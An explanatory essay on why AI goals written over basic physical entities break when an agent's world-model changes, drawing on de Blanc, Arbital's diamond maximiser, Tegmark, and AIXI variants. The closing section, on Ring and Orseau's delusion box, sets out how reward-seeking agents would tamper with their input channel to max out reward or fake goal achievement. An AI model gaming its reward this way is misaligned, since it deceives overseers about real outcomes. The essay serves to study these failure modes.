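# Why goals defined over the basic parts of the world are fragile, and how a goal can refer to higher-level objects

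## What does it mean to define a goal over the basic parts of the world?

In the broad sense common in decision theory, an agent is any person or thing that acts to achieve a goal. To choose between actions, it needs a model of how its actions affect the world and a rule for ranking the results. Designers of artificial agents usually write the rule in terms of the things in the model, so if the model contains atoms, the rule refers to atoms. This works as long as the model stays the same. But an agent that learns may replace its model with a better one that lacks the things the goal refers to, or treats them as compounds of something smaller. A small number of AI researchers have studied what then happens to the goal and how a designer might protect it. Their work overlaps with much older questions in the philosophy of science about how words keep their reference when theories change and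 what makes a kind of thing a real kind.

An "ontological crisis" is the state of an agent whose goal no longer matches its representation of the world. The term comes from de Blanc (2018), *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, a short paper that first appeared in 2011. "Ontology identification" is the engineering task of making an agent pursue the same outside facts while its representation of them changes. That term comes from Arbital, a site for explanatory articles that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky started. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* covers the general difficulty, and Yudkowsky (2015), *Diamond maximizer*, sets a test case.

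### The terms

Take a computer that runs the heating in a greenhouse. The computer is the agent, and its actions are to switch the heater on or off. Its *world-model* is everything it uses to predict what will happen: that glass leaks warmth, that nights are colder than days, that an open vent cools the place in minutes. The *ontology* is the part of the world-model that fixes what there is to make predictions about, here the air, the vent and the heater, with the states each can be in. (Philosophers also use the word for the study of what exists. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a master's thesis from the University of Tartu, warns against confusing the two uses.)

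A *utility function* assigns a number to each possible state, with higher numbers for better states. For example, it might assign 1 to every state in which the air is at 20 degrees and 0 to all others. The thermometer reading is an *observable* because the computer gets it directly from a sensor. Whether the vent is open is a *latent variable*. No sensor measures it, so the computer has to infer it from how fast the reading falls.

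De Blanc's formal agents have the same layout. An agent receives sensor symbols and outputs motor symbols, and between the two its model passes through hidden states that the agent never observes. Utilities are assigned to the hidden states because the people who build an agent care about what it does to the world and only indirectly about what its sensors register.

### A function without an input

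Write *O*₀ for the set of states that the agent's old ontology allows and *O*₁ for the set that its new one allows. The utility function is a map from the old states to the real numbers:

*U* : *O*₀ → ℝ

*U* is defined only for states in *O*₀. A state *s* in *O*₁ is not one of them, so *U*(*s*) is undefined rather than low or zero. The agent ranks an action *a* by its expected utility, the sum over states of *P*(*s* | *a*) × *U*(*s*), where *P*(*s* | *a*) is the probability of the state given the action. Once the states are those of *O*₁, the agent knows the probabilities but has no utilities to multiply them by, so it can't rank outcomes even if its model of the world is entirely correct. De Blanc concludes that the agent has to resolve the crisis before it can plan at all.

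Ordinary learning doesn't cause this problem. When the greenhouse computer learns that the vent is open, it moves probability from some states in *O*₀ to others, and *U* still applies to all of them. *Why Ontology Evolution is Essential in Modelling Scientific Discovery* (Bundy, 2008) makes the same distinction for scientific theories. Some discoveries change only scientists' beliefs, while others change the *signature*, the set of functions and arguments used to express those beliefs. For example, one function becomes two, or a quantity turns out to depend on something that nobody had listed as an argument.

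### The temperature-keeping agent

De Blanc gives the example of an agent that was taught classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a particular temperature. In the agent's physics, temperature depends on how atoms move, so its utility function does too. If a quantum ontology replaces the classical one, atoms are no longer basic or clearly delimited objects, and the new ontology may not refer to them at all. The old utility function still takes the movements of atoms as input, but the new model doesn't provide them.

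The function *U* can be split into two rules. *T* takes an arrangement of atoms *x* to a temperature, and *u* scores temperatures, so *U*(*x*) = *u*(*T*(*x*)). The change of physics does not affect *u*, so 20 degrees still scores 1. But *T* no longer has any inputs, so the agent needs a replacement that takes quantum states to temperatures. Physicists already have one, so this is an easy case. (De Blanc's general remedy instead translates new states back into old ones.) If the designer had stored only the finished function, as numbers attached to arrangements of atoms, the agent would be in a worse position, because the numbers alone would not show that the goal was about temperature.

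Temperature is a *higher-level object* in the sense that matters here: a thing or property that many different arrangements of basic entities can make up. Statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that connects the behaviour of bulk matter to that of its particles, makes the relation exact. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics* (2023) sets it out, the *micro-state* of a gas with *n* molecules consists of 6*n* numbers, three for the position and three for the momentum of each molecule. The *macro-state* consists of quantities such as volume and temperature, which people can measure at their own scale. Every micro-state *x* has exactly one macro-state *M*(*x*), so the pressure cannot change while every molecule keeps its position and momentum. The reverse does not hold. Swap the positions and momenta of two molecules and the gas is, for every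 purpose at the human scale, the same gas. All the micro-states that share a macro-state *M* form a region in the space of possibilities:

*X*ₘ = { *x* such that *M*(*x*) = *M* }

A toy count helps show why these regions are enormous. The temperature of a simple gas depends on the average energy of motion per molecule, not on how that energy is divided among the molecules. Suppose that energy comes in whole units. Four molecules can share ten units in 286 ways. Ten molecules can share twenty-five units, the same average, in more than 52 million ways. LibreTexts' *Disorder in Thermodynamic Entropy* gives liquid water at its freezing point about 10 to the power of 1.99 × 10²⁴ accessible micro-states, a figure that fits one mole, or about 18 grams. Written out, the number would have about two trillion trillion digits. No designer could list the arrangements that count as "20 degrees", so the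 goal has to contain a rule for recognising them, and that rule stops working under a new ontology.

The physics also does not settle which groupings deserve a name. The encyclopedia includes what macro-states are, and where the list of them comes from, among the fundamental questions for this approach to statistical mechanics. The problem is even harder for trees or persons, because their parts can also be arranged in countless ways and no formula plays the role of *T*.

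### No value, a flat value, a wrong value

De Blanc describes a goal that is undefined in the new ontology. In a working program, this might cause an error message or a halt. This is the most visible way for a goal to fail, and a cautious engineer would be tempted to patch it by making the goal return 0 whenever the model contains no atoms.

The patch gives the goal the same value everywhere. Every quantum state now scores 0, so heating the room and freezing it tie. One might expect an agent in this condition to sit idle. *Ontology identification*, another page from Arbital, whose own example is a machine built to make diamonds, explains why it may not. A constant utility on all universes of a certain type produces the same behaviour as a flat refusal to believe in them: either way, those universes drop out of the choice. Suppose that the agent keeps a small probability ε that the world has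 basic atoms after all. Then

expected utility of *a* = (1 − ε) × 0 + ε × (expected utility of *a* if there are basic atoms)

The factor ε shrinks the value of every option in the same proportion, so it doesn't change their ranking. However small ε is, the agent bases its whole decision on worlds that it considers almost certainly unreal, and works with full effort for their sake.

The goal is then tracking the wrong thing. Its value still varies with what the agent does, but the variation has little to do with what the designer had in mind. This failure doesn't require exotic hypotheses. Bundy recalls that before the chemist Joseph Black worked out latent heat in the eighteenth century, people conflated heat and temperature, so it seemed paradoxical that melting ice took in heat from its surroundings while its temperature stayed the same. Imagine an agent from before Black whose goal is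 to keep "heat" out of a block of ice. If it learns the new theory and attaches the old word to temperature, its utility function can stay at its maximum while the block melts completely, because the temperature doesn't change. Nothing in the agent need signal a fault. Pärnpuu makes the general point that a derailed evaluation may keep producing results, but skewed ones.

How an agent fails depends partly on how its designers built it. De Blanc's agent replaces its ontology with a new one in which its goal is undefined. The agent in *Ontology identification* can consider only universes made of classical atoms, so it never changes its ontology and its utility function always has an input. It fails by explaining new evidence in terms of classical atoms, however contorted the explanation becomes.

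### How ontologies change

In 1992 the philosopher Paul Thagard ranked the kinds of conceptual change in science from the mildest to the most radical. *Taking Up Thagard's Challenge* (Bozdag and De Benedetto, 2022) summarises his scale in eight steps. The first is adding an instance ("that blob in the distance is a whale"), and the last is changing the principle on which a whole classification rests. Thagard held that the standard logical theories of belief revision can model only the two mildest steps. Bozdag and De Benedetto build a formal system that revises concepts directly and can model every step except the last. Thagard's scale and Bundy's cases together give five types of change that bear on goals.

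| Change | Example | What a goal in the old terms leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An entity gains parts | Atoms turn out to consist of nuclei and electrons | Which combinations of parts count as the old entity |
| One kind splits | "Heat" becomes temperature and latent heat | Which successor the goal now refers to |
| Two kinds merge | The Morning Star and the Evening Star both turn out to be Venus | Whether one object counts once or twice |
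| An entity disappears | Astronomers posit the planet Vulcan to explain an orbit, and it does not exist | Whether there is anything left to aim at |
| The whole description changes | Darwin reclassifies living things by descent instead of form | Whether the old categories still mark out any group |

Thagard's scale ranks conceptual changes by their severity for science, which differs from their severity for goals. Gaining a part is only the third step on the scale, and Bozdag and De Benedetto's example is the discovery that whales have spleens. That discovery doesn't affect a goal of protecting whales, because nobody defined a whale as a thing without a spleen. But physics has repeatedly undergone the same type of change, with molecules, atoms and subatomic particles, as Thagard notes in a passage reproduced in ISSS's *Conceptual Changes (Thagard)*. A goal whose formula counts basic, partless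 tokens of carbon fails when carbon turns out to have parts. The damage depends at least as much on how the designer wrote the goal as on the size of the discovery.

Bundy argues that these changes happen daily in normal science, whenever someone decides that a pendulum can no longer be treated as frictionless for the problem at hand or that a calculation must include the solar wind. An agent that revises its models to make them faster or more accurate would encounter splits and mergers long before it discovered any new physics.

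### Sorting by danger and by difficulty

In 2011, the AI-safety researcher Stuart Armstrong published an informal typology, which Pärnpuu reprints, that sorts crises by their outcome. There is no danger if the world becomes incomprehensible to the AI, which Armstrong thinks very unlikely. The danger is low if the crisis scrambles the utility function so thoroughly that the AI cannot influence its value. If the AI can influence the scrambled function's value, the danger is very high, although people may be able to detect the change. The worst outcome is the old function with a lot of noise added, because the change is difficult to detect. Adding only a little noise is less dangerous, because some precautions may remain useful, but the danger is still high.

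None of these rows covers de Blanc's crisis, in which the goal has no defined value. Armstrong assumes that some utility function comes through, and his incomprehensible world is a failure of the model, not the goal. The function beyond the AI's influence comes close to a flat value. For example, it might give unrelated numbers to gas states that differ only in where single molecules are, and no heater or valve can steer a gas into one such state instead of its neighbour. The "low" rating for this function looks optimistic given the arithmetic with ε above. The function is safe only if the agent gives no weight to the possibility of influence, and a learning agent rarely has grounds for such certainty. In the remaining rows, the goal tracks the wrong thing to varying degrees.

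Pärnpuu instead sorts cases by difficulty, and argues that writers on the subject have treated several problems as one. Some changes alter the *granularity* of the model, its level of detail. The easiest of these can be handled with *bridge laws*, statements that connect a term of the old theory with a term of the new, as in the molecular theory of heat. Cases of *multiple realisability* are harder. For example, different combinations of genes produce blue eyes, and a human and a chimpanzee can both be in pain with different brain states. The hardest cases are pairs of theories whose concepts have no logical connection. Following the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, he cites Newton's mechanics and Einstein's relativity, in which the word "mass" has different meanings.

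Other changes concern *context*. The meaning of "person" has shifted with social practice and may shift again, without any discovery about what people consist of. The agent's surroundings can also grow. Pärnpuu imagines an agent that drives people to work for the sake of economic growth, learns astrophysics, and finds the effect of one car journey indistinguishable from zero on a cosmic scale. Shrinking all utilities in proportion does not change which action is best, so this case is weaker than it looks. A problem would arise if the wider universe offered new options that outweighed the old ones. Pärnpuu separately classes goals about entities that turn out not to exist as "warrantless goals", such as finding a sister who does not exist, and suspects that they are about as hard as the Feyerabend cases.

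Temperature fits awkwardly into this scheme. It is multiply realisable to an extreme degree, but one formula covers all the realisations, so a bridge law is enough. Pain is difficult mainly because its realisations share no common rule, and much less because there are so many of them. De Blanc's version of the case, which moves from classical to quantum physics, falls into yet another category, where Pärnpuu expects that an agent would need some grasp of the new theory as a whole. He grants that most real cases mix his categories, and he expects the problems to unify in the end, since the human brain is a single system and copes with a wide variety of them.

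For now, he recommends starting with the easy cases. The difficulty, which he describes himself, is that the programmers building the agent cannot foresee what it will later learn. They therefore cannot choose which type of change it meets.

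## What does a diamond-maximising agent do when atoms turn out to have parts?

Arbital's test case is a machine whose only goal is to turn as much of the physical universe as possible into diamond. Chemists define diamond as carbon in which each atom has covalent bonds (shared pairs of electrons) with four other carbon atoms, so the amount of diamond in the world is the number of carbon atoms with four such bonds. With a goal like happiness or fairness, arguments about what the word means would distract from the separate problem of how a machine finds the thing in its model of the world.

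To simplify the designer's task, the thought experiment gives the agent unlimited computing power, a processor that nothing in its surroundings can reach, and no rivals of its own kind. Arbital argues that if nobody can make even this agent pursue diamond, then probably nobody can make one pursue the far more complex things that people value.

Even the chemist's definition counts some carbon atoms that aren't in diamond. Each molecule of neopentane, a gas at room temperature, has one carbon atom bonded to four others, and that atom meets the definition. This does little harm, because a machine that maximises the count does better by making diamond, where nearly every atom qualifies, than by making neopentane, where one carbon atom in five does.

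The hard part is connecting the definition to the machine's model. A programmer may not know what carbon is ultimately made of. She can define it as an atom with six protons in its nucleus, and a proton as a combination of quarks, but she has no guarantee that quarks are the lowest level. Or she may know the physics completely but not know where to find carbon in the machine's memory. Arbital calls these difficulties the unknown substrate and the unknown representation. Two imaginary agents, AIXI-tl and AIXI-atomic, show how each one arises.

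### Looking for diamonds inside a program

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised. Its hypotheses about the world are computer programs. Any program counts as a hypothesis if it takes the agent's actions as input and prints a sequence of sensor readings and rewards. AIXI rejects the programs that have mispredicted its sensors so far and weights the survivors by their length:

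weight of program *q* ∝ 2^(−length of *q* in bits)

Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so short programs dominate. AIXI then calculates the weighted average reward that the surviving programs predict for each course of action and chooses the one with the highest average. No real computer could do this for every possible program. AIXI-tl is a finite version that considers only programs that are shorter than *l* bits and finish within time *t*.

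To build a diamond maximiser by keeping the predictions and replacing the reward with a count of diamonds, a designer must specify what the count takes as its input. If the agent's sensor is a webcam, a program's output is a stream of predicted webcam data, which the designer can interpret because it has to match the data the webcam will send. The program can compute that output in any way. Its working memory may well contain an atom-by-atom model of the room, but no general rule turns the working memory of an arbitrary program into a number of carbon atoms.

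Two programs can also make the same predictions about everything the webcam will ever record and still differ on where the diamonds are. For example, one program might have a diamond inside a steel box that nobody will ever open, while the other has a pebble of the same weight there. The sensor data can't show which program is right, and a designer who looked inside the programs couldn't tell which one had the diamond.

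In a more extreme example from Arbital, a program might predict the webcam's data well because it simulates an entire universe in which a superintelligent civilisation evolves and has some motive for guessing the next piece of data. To work out the amount of diamond from that program, the utility function would have to decode the simulated universe, find the civilisation and decode its thoughts. Even then, this would work only if somebody there had worked out how much diamond exists in the world outside the program.

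AIXI's hypotheses are programs that take in its actions and output sensor readings, and AIXI treats everything else about them as a black box. It can therefore maximise a function of its sensory input, but not a quantity in its environment, such as the amount of diamond. A goal of seeing pictures of diamonds would be easy to write, but the agent could meet it by taking control of the webcam.

### A universe with carbon in it

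AIXI-atomic avoids the black box because all its hypotheses have the same format. Imagine programmers around 1900 who know about atoms but not about nuclei. They store each atom as a type number followed by a list of the atoms it bonds with, and carbon is type 6. Every hypothesis is a complete simulated universe *w* in this format, so the goal takes one line:

*U*(*w*) = the number of type-6 atoms in *w* whose lists contain exactly four type-6 atoms

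Arbital has to make two generous assumptions for the agent to run. The first is that the simulation rules include whatever makeshift corrections they need to fit everything the programmers have observed. Without them, classical physics fails even for some everyday phenomena. For example, it implies that a hot object should give off unlimited energy at short wavelengths (the ultraviolet catastrophe). The second assumption lets the agent know where it is in each simulated universe. Every universe contains exactly one machine of the agent's kind, with a fixed rule for translating the simulated light that falls on its webcam into webcam data.

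On each turn, the agent updates the probability of each of its universes based on what the webcam has shown. It runs each universe forward under each possible action, counts the diamond over some finite period, and averages the counts by probability. It then takes the action with the highest average. If the world really consisted of classical atoms, it is hard to see what would stop this agent from filling it with diamond.

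The world is not made of classical atoms, and eventually the webcam shows events that the corrected rules do not cover, such as one element turning into another. The agent can't switch to nuclear physics, because its hypotheses don't include a universe where atoms have parts. It could add a special rule for each surprise. If each rule takes *k* bits to describe, *n* surprises take *n* × *k* bits. Or it could suppose that somewhere in the atomic universe, an enormous computer built from classical atoms simulates quantum physics and controls what the webcam receives. This requires a fixed number of bits, *K*, to describe the laws of quantum physics and the computer's design. Once *n* × *k* is larger than *K*, the computer is the simpler explanation. If its description is shorter by only 100 bits, the agent favours it by odds of about 10³⁰ to 1.

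Arbital predicts that AIXI-atomic would reach this conclusion. It seems absurd to people because they can consider the possibility that the world is simply quantum-mechanical, but the agent has done its statistics correctly with the hypotheses it was given.

If the agent is right, a diamond on the laboratory bench is a pattern in the giant computer's memory, and its carbon atoms are numbers that the computer stores. *U* counts only type-6 atoms in the universe that contains the computer, so it doesn't count these. AIXI-atomic therefore tries to maximise the amount of diamond in that outer universe.

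Arbital leaves open what such an agent would do. Everything the agent sees comes out of the supposed simulation, so it has almost no evidence about how much carbon there is outside, who built the computer, or whether any action could influence its builders. It would have to rely almost entirely on which outer universes are simplest to describe. Its unlimited computing power would let it do this perfectly, but it would still have no way to discover a mistake.

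When chemists learned about the nucleus, they concluded that carbon atoms had always been nuclei with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and they went on believing in diamonds. An agent that did the same would be *rebinding* its goal, which means attaching a term in the utility function to a new referent after the ontology has changed. When Arbital described the problem, it had no candidate formula for rebinding, even for an agent with unlimited computing power. Even if carbon is defined by its six protons, someone has to decide whether a heavier variety such as carbon-14 counts.

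A modern programmer could avoid this failure by building quantum physics into the agent's hypotheses from the start. But people have known about quantum fields for less than a century, and something else may lie beneath them. Arbital recommends a design that doesn't require knowing the final theory of physics during development. Failing that, the designers should at least state prominently that everything depends on having the final theory.

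### Why a constant utility works like disbelief

Adding nuclear and quantum universes to AIXI-atomic's hypotheses would not be enough if the designer left the utility function alone. *U* detects no type-6 atoms in a quantum universe, so it returns the same number, *c*, whatever happens there. The agent could now believe the truth about physics, but like the temperature-keeping agent patched to return 0, it would still choose as if quantum universes had zero probability.

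Call the universes with basic carbon atoms *A* and the ones without them *N*. The expected utility of an action *a* has a part from each group:

*EU*(*a*) = *P*(*N*) × *c* + Σ *P*(*w*) × *U*(*w*, *a*), where the sum runs over the universes *w* in *A*

The term *P*(*N*) × *c* is the same for every action, since the agent's choice doesn't alter which laws of physics hold. When the agent compares *a* with another action *b*, the term cancels:

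*EU*(*a*) − *EU*(*b*) = Σ *P*(*w*) × [*U*(*w*, *a*) − *U*(*w*, *b*)], over *A* only

If an agent gives the universes in *N* zero probability, the difference is the same sum divided by *P*(*A*), because its remaining probabilities have to add up to 1. As before, multiplying by a common positive factor doesn't change the ranking. The result also holds for long-term plans that depend on what the agent will see along the way. The constant can differ between universes in *N*, as long as the agent's actions can't change it within any of them.

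Some numbers make the result more vivid. An agent gives a probability of 0.999999 to universes where its utility is constant, say at 0, and one in a million to atomic universes. Action X adds 1,000 diamonds in the atomic universe and does nothing anywhere else. Action Y does nothing in either. The expected gain from X is

0.999999 × 0 + 0.000001 × 1,000 = 0.001 diamonds

The expected gain from Y is 0, so the agent chooses X. An agent that was certain it was in the atomic universe would expect 1,000 diamonds from X and make the same choice.

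Now suppose we improve Y so that it makes a billion ordinary diamonds, which contain quarks, in the universe that is almost certainly real.

| How the agent values universes without basic carbon | Expected diamonds from X | Expected diamonds from Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant utility of 0 | 0.001 | 0 | X |
| Probability of zero | 1,000 | 0 | X |
| Counts diamonds that contain quarks | 0.001 | 999,999,000 | Y |

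The agent in the top row gives up a billion real diamonds for a one-in-a-million chance of a thousand diamonds in the atomic universe. It would choose Y instead if Y were worth slightly more than a thousandth of a diamond to it in the likely universes. The improbable atomic universe controls the decision only because the agent assigns the same utility to every outcome in the other universes.

One in a million is too high. AIXI's weighting makes a hypothesis about a million times less likely than its rival if it needs about twenty more bits, and a plan for a computer that simulates all of quantum physics would surely need far more than that. Even at a lower probability, the agent would still choose X.

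Arbital therefore describes AIXI-atomic as an agent that cares only about ontologically fundamental carbon, meaning carbon atoms that aren't made of smaller parts. Correcting the agent's beliefs about physics wouldn't change what it cares about.

The same page compares the agent to a person who learns that reality is only "atoms and the void", as the Greek philosopher Democritus put it, and wonders what this means for love or free will. People have a built-in way of representing other people, and their feelings respond to that representation. Describing someone as a cloud of atoms doesn't trigger those feelings, so a person who takes that description as the whole truth may conclude that nothing matters. The comparison is loose, because people don't apply a fixed formula to a list of atoms, and many learn chemistry without losing their affection for anyone.

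### Can an agent with a fixed ontology have a crisis?

One reply to the story of AIXI-atomic is that its goal hasn't been affected. A reader made a similar objection in the comments on Stuart Armstrong's typology of ontological crises, published on the discussion forum LessWrong in October 2011, five months after de Blanc's paper. The reader argued that the agents Armstrong had in mind could never abandon their ontology. Their designers specify a *prior*, the probabilities an agent starts with before it has any evidence, and write the utility function in the terms of that prior. Evidence can shift probability among the hypotheses in the prior, but it can't add new ones. Such an agent would either become more and more confused or find some way to model its observations in the original terms. Either way, its utility function would still apply.

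AIXI-atomic never goes through the crisis that de Blanc describes, because *U* always has an input. If the agent's hypotheses could express very little, the evidence would eventually contradict them all and leave it with no usable predictions. But its hypotheses describe universes of atoms, and atoms can form computers. A large enough computer can simulate any physics that a program can describe, so AIXI-atomic can always find another explanation for the evidence.

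But a utility function that always returns a number may still return the wrong one. The programmers wanted diamonds in the real world and wrote a formula that would have counted them if their physics had been right. After the quantum evidence comes in, the formula counts something in a universe that doesn't exist, and the agent has no reason to stop or ask for help. The commenter concedes most of this, and adds that a function written by human designers may no longer correspond to reality as they intended. The objection does show that "crisis" is a poor name for what happens to this kind of agent.

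A reader commenting on Arbital's own page makes a different objection, that the problem is an artefact of the toy example. Diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to specify a model of the world by hand and point to the diamonds in it. The commenter thinks this approach clearly won't work for any serious goal, and almost as clearly won't work for diamond. A realistic agent would learn what a word refers to from experience, and its beliefs about the referent would change with its beliefs about physics. The dispute began over a natural safeguard, having a confused agent ask its programmers. Arbital's worry is that if the agent's definition of a programmer mentions carbon atoms, it may be unable to find any programmers just when it needs them. The commenter replies that whatever process taught the agent what a programmer is should work equally well under the new theory.

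This is a persuasive criticism of hand-written goals, and AIXI-atomic shouldn't be taken as a forecast of how anyone will build a machine. It is less clear whether learning removes the problem. A learner's experience of diamonds consists of sensor data and perhaps some labels, which many different things in its model could have produced. The design still has to determine which of those things the goal is about. The commenter grants that getting agents to care about things in the outside world does seem to be a real problem, and objects mainly to this way of describing it.

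### Would a complete physical description be safer?

One possible response to AIXI-atomic is to ask for a more physical goal, with every detail settled in advance. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, Tegmark (2014) considers such a goal for a machine whose decisions could affect the entire future of the universe. Goals such as winning a chess game are clear because their context is narrow and they come to an end, but a goal for the whole future has no such limits. Leaving quantum effects aside, he argues, a truly well-defined version would have to specify how all the particles in the universe should be arranged at the end of time.

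He finds several problems with this. Time may have no definite end. If the particles reach the chosen arrangement earlier, they will usually not stay in it. Somebody also has to specify which arrangement is best, using a "goodness" function that gives a value to each of more than a googolplex of possible arrangements (a googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). The vast majority of these contain no stars, planets or people, so human experience offers no guidance about how good they are.

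A goal is well defined if it gives every arrangement of matter a value, so it doesn't need to specify one exact arrangement. A short rule can assign these values without a list. Counting diamond, for example, gives a number to any arrangement of classical atoms and treats all arrangements with the same number as equal, wherever the rest of the matter is. The timing problem still applies, because somebody has to choose the finite period over which Arbital's agent maximises diamond. If the period is an hour, the agent should start on the nearest lump of graphite, but if it is a million years, the agent should probably spend the first few centuries building factories.

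Tegmark lists quantities that seem rigorously definable in terms of particles, including the universe's computing capacity and the fraction of its matter in the form of a chosen organism, such as humans or *E. coli*. He concludes that the only goals programmers can currently write that are guaranteed to stay well defined as an AI becomes more intelligent are goals in purely physical quantities, such as particle arrangements, energy and entropy. AIXI-atomic is a counterexample to a simple reading of this guarantee. Its goal is purely physical, referring only to atoms and bonds, but it fails because the physics it assumes is wrong. Tegmark himself notes that we still don't fully know the laws of physics.

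Some physical quantities have lasted better than others. Energy remained part of physics after relativity and quantum mechanics, but relativity showed that an object at rest has energy because it has mass. An agent told in 1900 to gather as much energy as possible would then have had to decide whether a brick counted as a vast store of it. Entropy, in the coarse-grained sense that Tegmark mentions, depends on which micro-states one groups together, so it again raises the question of which higher-level descriptions to use.

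His argument is stronger for goals that aren't physical. In his example, programmers tell an AI to maximise the number of human souls that go to heaven. The AI begins by encouraging compassion and church attendance, then develops a complete scientific account of human beings and discovers that there are no souls. He suspects that "maximise the meaningfulness of human life" could also turn out to be undefined. So the goals people want may be undefined, and nobody has reason to want the ones that physics can define, including maximising diamond. A working diamond maximiser would have a use for the carbon in human bodies, and its goal would give it no reason to leave people alive.

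### Models with several levels

All these agents represent the world at the finest level of detail their physics allows, which no real machine could do. A one-carat diamond weighs a fifth of a gram and contains about 10²² atoms. Listing them at ten bytes each would take a hundred trillion gigabytes. A *bounded* agent, one with limited memory and time, has to describe most things more coarsely.

Arbital expects such an agent to have a "multi-level map". The agent knows in principle that an aeroplane consists of atoms, but its model of the aeroplane has wings in it. It thinks about wings when it does aerodynamics, atoms when it does chemistry, and nuclei when it designs a reactor. It might model a diamond as just a weight and a position when planning how to ship it, and as a lattice of atoms only when working out how to grow one.

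If this agent had the utility function from AIXI-atomic, a warehouse would score zero however many diamonds it held, because the shipping model contains no type-6 atoms. The agent would model atoms only when it examined a particular stone closely, so the score would rise each time it examined another one, although the number of diamonds in the world stayed the same. The goal would fail in both ways without any new discovery in physics.

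A programmer could fix this by hand with a rule that converts each fifth of a gram labelled "diamond" into 10²² atoms. The rule would work until the agent reorganised its records. An agent that plans drilling operations might find it faster to group diamond with other very hard materials. One that makes electronics might split diamond into several categories according to impurities. Both changes would improve the agent's model, but they would also remove the label that the programmer's rule depends on.

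The levels might also be part of the solution. If the goal were attached to a higher-level concept of diamond, and the agent had a sound way of connecting that concept to its current beliefs about the lower level, then discovering nuclei would change the connection but not the goal. When the Arbital page was written, it listed no known proposal for how to do probability theory with such maps between levels, even with infinite computing power. Its notes suggest starting with only two levels, perhaps with a half adder, a simple circuit that adds two binary digits. An agent could describe the circuit by the sum it produces or by its parts. The method would have to let the agent fill in only some of the lower level, handle uncertainty, and learn its maps from evidence instead of receiving one that a programmer had made for that case.

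According to the notes, the prospects are fairly good for an AI that runs on known algorithms it can't rewrite. Its way of representing the world may be stable enough for programmers to read each update and adjust the goal themselves, provided the updates come slowly enough or most of them leave the important levels intact. An agent that is free to improve its own model offers no such assurance, and it can run into trouble without discovering new physics. According to Arbital, it will probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it learns anything new about what they consist of.

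## Could the goal be stated in terms that no discovery would overturn?

Any revision of physics could leave a goal about atoms without a clear meaning, so some researchers have looked for terms that would keep their meaning whatever physicists discovered. The main candidates are the agent's own sensor data, the causes of that data, and the computations that the universe carries out.

### Goals about sensor data

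De Blanc observes that the set of sensor sequences an agent could receive is a part of its ontology that never changes. A webcam with a fixed format can deliver only certain streams of bits, and discovering quarks changes how probable each stream is without adding new ones. If the utility function assigns a number to every stream, the agent can still calculate expected utilities after any scientific discovery. This works only while the hardware stays the same. De Blanc assumes fixed sensors and motors, and leaves open what an agent should do when someone replaces them.

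AIXI has a goal of this kind, because it maximises the reward that arrives through an input channel. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend AIXI to a much wider class of preferences over *histories*, meaning complete records of what the agent did and received. They require the utility function to be continuous, which means that a long enough beginning of a history determines its utility to any desired precision. This guarantees that a best policy exists. As an example of what can happen without continuity, they describe an agent that gets a single reward of 1 − 1/*t* for first pressing a button at step *t*. Pressing at step 10 earns 0.9 and pressing at step 100 earns 0.99. Pressing one step later always earns more, so no policy is best.

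This theory is still incomplete, because some of AIXI's hypotheses are programs that stop making predictions at some point, and no algorithm can remove them all. Suppose the only possible readings are 0 and 1, and a hypothesis gives a 0.5 probability that the next one is 0 and a 0.3 probability that it is 1. The missing 0.2 is called the *semimeasure loss*. Many researchers treat it as the chance that the agent dies, so the designer has to decide how much utility to assign to a history that ends early. Wyeth and Hutter suggest treating it as complete ignorance about what comes next. They then calculate expected utility with a *Choquet integral*, which here means assigning the missing probability to the worst possible continuation.

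The choice can reverse the agent's decision. In one example, action 1 always earns a reward of 1. Action 2 earns a reward of 2, but each time the agent chooses it, the interaction has a 50% chance of ending before the reward arrives. A reward at step *t* is weighted by 2^(−*t*).

- Always choosing 1: 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1
- Always choosing 2, if a break means death: 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3
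- Always choosing 2, if a break means ignorance: 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3

The extra 2/3 in the last line comes from assuming the smallest possible reward, 1, at every step after the break. The agent plays safe if it treats silence as death and takes the risk if it treats silence as ignorance. This difference disappears if a reward of 0 is also possible. So even a goal that no discovery in physics can overturn depends on a decision about cases its author may not have considered.

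De Blanc rejects goals defined over an agent's sensor readings because the agent's builders care about those readings only indirectly. He adds that a reward signal comes from a system outside the utility function, and the agent may try to manipulate that system.

### Agents that control their own inputs

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, made this worry precise with an imaginary device called the *delusion box*, which sits between the world and the agent's sensors. The box applies a function *d* to each observation *o*ₑ from the world, and the agent receives *d*(*o*ₑ). The agent can program *d* however it likes. The box stands for any shortcut that a capable agent might find in the real world, such as rewiring the hardware that delivers its reward. Ring and Orseau considered four versions of AIXI, each with a different utility function.

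| Agent | What gives it utility | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in its sensor data | Sets the reward to the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Sensor data that show the goal achieved, the sooner the better | Produces that data itself if this is quicker |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of the next reading | Feeds itself a predictable sequence |
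| Knowledge-seeking | Readings that rule out as many hypotheses as possible | Avoids using it consistently |

For the reinforcement-learning agent, let *p* be its probability that the box exists and *r* the average reward it expects without the box, where the maximum is 1. Using the box is worth at least *p*, and not using it is worth at most *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*). The agent will therefore use the box once *p* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*), if not sooner. If *r* is 0.5, that threshold is two thirds, and exploration can raise *p* above it. The goal-seeking agent has a lower threshold because each step of delay halves the value of its goal. If reaching the goal without the box takes ten steps and faking the result with it takes three, a probability above 1 in 128 is enough.

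The knowledge-seeking agent is an exception because it learns nothing from data it has written itself. But its goal is very specialised, and few people want an agent that only collects surprises. Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and "arguments" because they don't have full proofs of all of them, but the conclusion about rewards is still hard to avoid. Mennen (2012), in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, also expects AIXI to take over its input channel and observe good things instead of making them happen.

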